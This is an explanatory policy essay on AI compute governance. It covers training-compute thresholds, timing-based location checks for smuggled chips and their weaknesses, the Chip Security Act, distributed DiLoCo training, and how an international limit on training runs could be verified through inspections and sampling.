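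Anthropic had expected its models to grow faster. In early 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by the academic Ethan Mollick that Willison reproduces.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI measures this by comparing models' test scores with the compute used to train them, which separates the gains due to better software from those due to more chips. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If it continued at that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in

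**log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years**

or about 15 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 could then be matched with 10²⁵ by the spring of 2027. Any fixed threshold would miss more capable models each year.

Regulators could lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most developers, so the change might affect it more, which he said would be reasonable.

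A lower threshold would make the operators' job much harder. A developer needs only about 3,800 H100s to complete 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The Chinese company that flew hard drives to Malaysia had about 2,400 advanced chips. If they were H100s, it would have needed nearly four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but less than five months to reach 10²⁵. Many more operators can supply a cluster of that size, and many more customers can afford one. The proposal protects privacy mainly by affecting only a handful of giant companies, and each reduction in the threshold would weaken that protection.

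Some people concluded that the figures undermine other policies as well as thresholds. The forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, and called them bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Such agreements assume that clusters too small to monitor are also too small to be dangerous.

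Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5 used three times that many, and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third as much compute. If both guesses are right, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

There are other reasons to think compute still matters. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help most in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small developer that copied the method would gain much less than a large one. Compute may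 therefore remain a fair guide to which companies are ahead, even as it becomes a worse guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

Heim and colleagues had expected algorithms to improve, and said that regulators would have to keep revising the threshold and look for other signs of risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one such sign, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought this much better than measuring compute alone, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

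Kaplan supports sharing the figures but sees drawbacks in using them as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Also, a cloud operator can count a customer's chip-hours but would have to trust the developer to report the loss accurately.

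## Checking where chips are, and training across many sites

A cloud operator's records cover only the chips in its own buildings, so they cannot show where smuggled chips have gone. Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips into China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left for China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

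Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity over a network, which a replica cannot do even if it carries the right sticker. The time a chip takes to respond also gives an upper limit on its distance from the computer that queried it.

### Locating a chip by timing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange:

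1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Because the number is unpredictable, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel both ways, which gives

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

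No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres per second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The longer limit is safer to use, because a smuggler might send the signal partly by radio.

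Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away and Shanghai is much further, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be in either place. A chip across the border in Johor could respond in a millisecond or two.

A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested line, and its owner can add any amount of delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore uses timing to show that a chip is near a landmark, but not to show that it is outside a forbidden country. Using several landmarks narrows the possible area, since the chip must be within range of every landmark it answered quickly. In the paper's measurements, the method located a B200 chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 to within 298 kilometres where the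 nearest landmark was further away.

The server also has to allow for ordinary network delays, because a limit set at the fastest reply it has ever received would reject legitimate chips whenever the network is busy. But *5G CATS* (2026) calculates that every extra millisecond lets a cheater place a chip about 100 kilometres farther away by fibre. An attacker with a fast private line can avoid congestion and use the allowance for distance instead.

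*5G CATS* deals with mobile networks, where the problem is severe. On a standard 5G network, honest replies took between 27 and 57 milliseconds, and a 750-kilometre detour added less than one millisecond to the median. In a simulation, a faster type of 5G connection cut the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, and the server could then reject every reply sent through a 300-kilometre relay.

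All this assumes the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could leave a small computer in Johor to answer the landmark while the chip ran in Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips.

#### What a location does not reveal

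A location check based on response times would not have exposed the rental in Jakarta, because it doesn't identify who is using the chips or what they are running. Indosat's 2,304 chips could have passed a check from a landmark server in Indonesia every day while INF Tech's engineers used them from Shanghai.

Location verification would be more useful in the Megaspeed investigation, where it could help distinguish smuggling from rental. If the chips' response times showed that they were in Malaysia, investigators could concentrate on the rentals. If the chips did not respond, someone would have to explain where they were.

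Avellar and Grunewald point out another gap. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so the method cannot locate chips between the factory and the data centre, when smugglers often divert shipments. A smuggler can also keep chips off the public internet after installing them. The landmark then receives no reply, so the scheme works only if failing to reply has some consequence.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

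Location verification costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the chips' built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

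In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software, mainly to monitor the condition of customers' chips. Starting with the Blackwell generation, it also estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler presumably would not.

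The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

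The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Timing is one option, but Commerce could accept periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. That worry seems reasonable given the replica servers.

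The chip industry's public position is that this technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Both statements could be true if the association meant reliable tracking of every exported chip and Nvidia meant a location signal. The prototype and Nvidia's own product support Foster on whether a location signal is feasible.

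The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, listed it among three chip bills that senators meant to add to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill.

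#### Security, privacy and trust

Every new way of contacting a chip is also a new way to attack it, and the danger is greater if a failed check does more than raise an alarm. *5G CATS* proposes short "leases", under which a chip that misses a check stops computing until it passes the next one. This deals with smugglers who disconnect their chips, but a network fault or a hostile government that blocked the landmarks could also stop an honest customer's work. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

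Supporters of the present Act reject the comparison with a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. But the clause it cites only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring them. That would stop Commerce from demanding a kill switch, but seems to leave a manufacturer free to add one.

The privacy problem is easier to solve. A company may not want Nvidia or the US government to know where it keeps its chips, but a location accurate only to 100 kilometres reveals little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests that the chip could measure the delay itself, without revealing its identity to the landmark, and then report only that it is in a permitted area.

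Foreign buyers have to trust whoever writes the software, and some do not. Tom's Hardware reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible verification functions in its chips, and that it is unclear whether Nvidia can disable a chip remotely. Buyers elsewhere might accept tracking in exchange for easier access to chips. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* (2026) reproduces NBC News reporting in which the Act's supporters argue that it would let companies sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fearing that the chips would be moved elsewhere. BIS's November rule makes that exchange more attractive to both countries, but the Act does not promise easier licences.

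### Training one model at several sites

A government learns more from locating chips if a large training run has to happen in one place. Large runs have had to happen in one place mainly because the chips need to exchange so much data.

In ordinary synchronised training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. In each step, every group calculates a small change to every weight. The groups then average their changes, apply the result to all the copies and begin the next step together, so a slow connection delays every chip.

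If a model has 100 billion parameters and the change to each one takes up two bytes, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. With steps of 10 seconds, each site has to send an average of 160 gigabits per second to keep up.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces this traffic by letting the copies diverge for a while. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps, subtracts the weights it started with from those it has now, and sends the difference. All the sites then calculate

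**new weights = old weights + step size × average change across sites**

and start again from the same point. (The full method also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so that one unusual round has less effect.) Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold:

| For each site, over 100,000 steps | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
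| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data sent | 20 petabytes | 40 terabytes |
| Average speed needed | 160 gigabits per second | 0.32 gigabits per second |

An office internet connection can carry the traffic in the last column.

In the DeepMind team's main test, eight groups of chips exchanging updates every 500 steps produced a model as good as ordinary training did. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters. In a 2025 follow-up, Zachary Charles and colleagues trained models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that splitting the work reduced quality less as models grew. This is encouraging for training across sites, but the leading models are at least a hundred times larger than that.

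DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory needed at each site, which still holds a full copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store both the weights and the values used to update them. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting other uses of memory. Researchers are trying to split a single copy between distant sites, but that again requires constant communication between them. For now, a network of home gaming computers is poorly suited to training a leading model, though a network of medium-sized data centres might work well.

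#### The largest runs so far

The biggest multi-site runs are by companies that own fast private networks and do not need DiLoCo. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, on several groups of 8,960 of its own chips in more than one data centre, using ordinary synchronised training. It reported that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. Most of the remaining time went to recovering from faults and similar interruptions, so the distance between sites slowed training very little.

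Runs over the public internet are far smaller. The largest with published details by the spring of 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Participants each supplied eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged heavily compressed updates. They computed for about 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data, which kept the chips busy

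**20 ÷ (20 + 70/60) ≈ 94%**

of the time. Distance can cost more. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 H100s on three continents, and kept them busy 83% of the time. With all the machines in the United States, the figure was 96%. None of these percentages includes any loss of quality from exchanging less often.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B therefore used

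**6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations**

or about one two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that American lawmakers have used.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as leading models, but that their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. It will probably take longer, because the internet runs started from almost nothing and depend on participants who could rent out their chips instead.

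Splitting a company's own training across sites is more realistic. In another analysis, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across sites thousands of kilometres apart and found it feasible if enough fibre connected them. It expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, since a single site is simpler to run. Developers would divide the work mainly because one place couldn't supply enough electricity.

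#### Hiding a large run

The leading developers are not hiding their computing sites, and outsiders can easily find one as large as Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It was the largest operating site in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. That would be enough for roughly 490,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 140 kilowatts per rack of 72.

A developer that wanted to hide a training run could use smaller sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 38,000 H100s, which the developer could split among 40 buildings with 950 each. Each building would draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, which is ordinary for a data centre. The sites would also avoid the constant long-distance traffic of synchronised training. But the developer would still have to obtain 38,000 chips, so splitting the run would hide it much better from satellites than from a government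 that tracks chip sales.

Distributed training also weakens BIS's limit on renting to Chinese companies. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five operators could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 98 days under ideal conditions, or about 118 days if it lost the same share of time as INTELLECT-1's training did across three continents. BIS would also find it harder to treat the sites as linked, because they would exchange only a few updates a day over the internet. The rule would still slow the company down, and 3,500 H100s are far too few to catch up with the leading developers.

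### Checking an international limit on training

No international agreement limits AI training. Suppose several governments agreed to declare every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips and to tell each other about any training run above 10²⁵ operations. They would need to know that the declared sites had no unreported runs above that limit and that there were no large undeclared sites.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would miss | Does it need the host's consent? |
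|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a government says its chips are | Sites it leaves out | Yes |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Small sites, and what any site is computing | No |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how many chips are running, and when | The purpose of the work | Yes for meters on site, no for heat seen from above |
| Sales records | How many chips a country has bought | Smuggled chips and those the country makes itself | No, if the seller's government has the records |
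| Timing checks | That a particular chip is near a declared site | Disconnected chips, users and jobs | In practice yes, since the host can block the messages |
| Inspections | Which chips are in the racks, and whether they work | Undeclared sites and anything moved beforehand | Yes |
| Chip records | How much a chip has computed, and possibly on what | Chips that lack the necessary hardware | Yes, from the owner and usually the host |

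Without a state's permission, other countries can therefore learn roughly how many chips it has bought and where its largest sites are, but not what the chips are doing. Intelligence services and whistleblowers could sometimes reveal this, but no treaty can depend on them.

A site that draws 100 megawatts could be training one huge model or serving millions of users, and the power draw alone doesn't show which. It also gives only a rough count of chips. A 5% error in the reading is 5 megawatts, enough to run about 3,500 H100s, which is the size of the five rentals above.

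#### Inspections and sampling

Inspectors can test chips as well as look at them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests setting a puzzle so large that only many chips working together in one place could solve it in time. This would catch a state that had moved half its declared chips elsewhere, even if it had left nonworking replicas in their place.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking for individual chips back. For export controls, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Parties to a treaty would have to choose somewhere neutral. The chance of catching a cheat is

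**1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^number of requests**

If 1% of the chips were missing, 300 requests would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. A country with 100,000 registered chips would have to send in 0.3% of them. Data centres already replace some of their chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

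Sampling works only for chips on the register. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began assessing each country's nuclear activity as a whole, using information from many sources. An AI agreement would need the same approach, comparing declared chips with factory output, sales and electricity use. Distributed training makes this comparison more important, because undeclared chips no longer have to be in one big building to train a model together.

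#### Records made by the chip

Inspectors who find 10,000 working chips still don't know what those chips did last month. The operator's logs might show it, but the operator could alter them. If the hardware recorded each chip's work and signed the record, the record would be harder to falsify. A treaty could then require a developer to account for every chip-hour, whether its chips were at one site or many.

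Today's chips are probably not secure enough for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older, weaker firmware, but that this is likely insufficient, so manufacturers might need to design new chips. It rates timing-based location checks as highly feasible by comparison, though imprecise. A longer-term idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip to enforce agreed rules, for example by blocking the chip from joining a training run above the limit. The paper argues that if this processor were tamper-proof, nobody would need to verify the chip's location, because governments could apply the rules remotely.

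The United States could require such hardware as a condition of sale, as it already attaches conditions to chip sales to the Gulf. A treaty between rivals would be harder, because China would have little reason to believe records signed with keys that an American company created, and American officials would feel the same about records from Huawei's chips. Both sides would have to examine the design and share control of the keys and landmark servers, which might mean showing each other technology they now try to keep secret.

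A host country can also withdraw its consent to inspections. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. DeepSeek, by comparison, trained V3 in about two months. If a state with enough chips expelled AI inspectors, other governments might have only weeks to respond before it finished training a model, and it could copy the weights abroad the same day.
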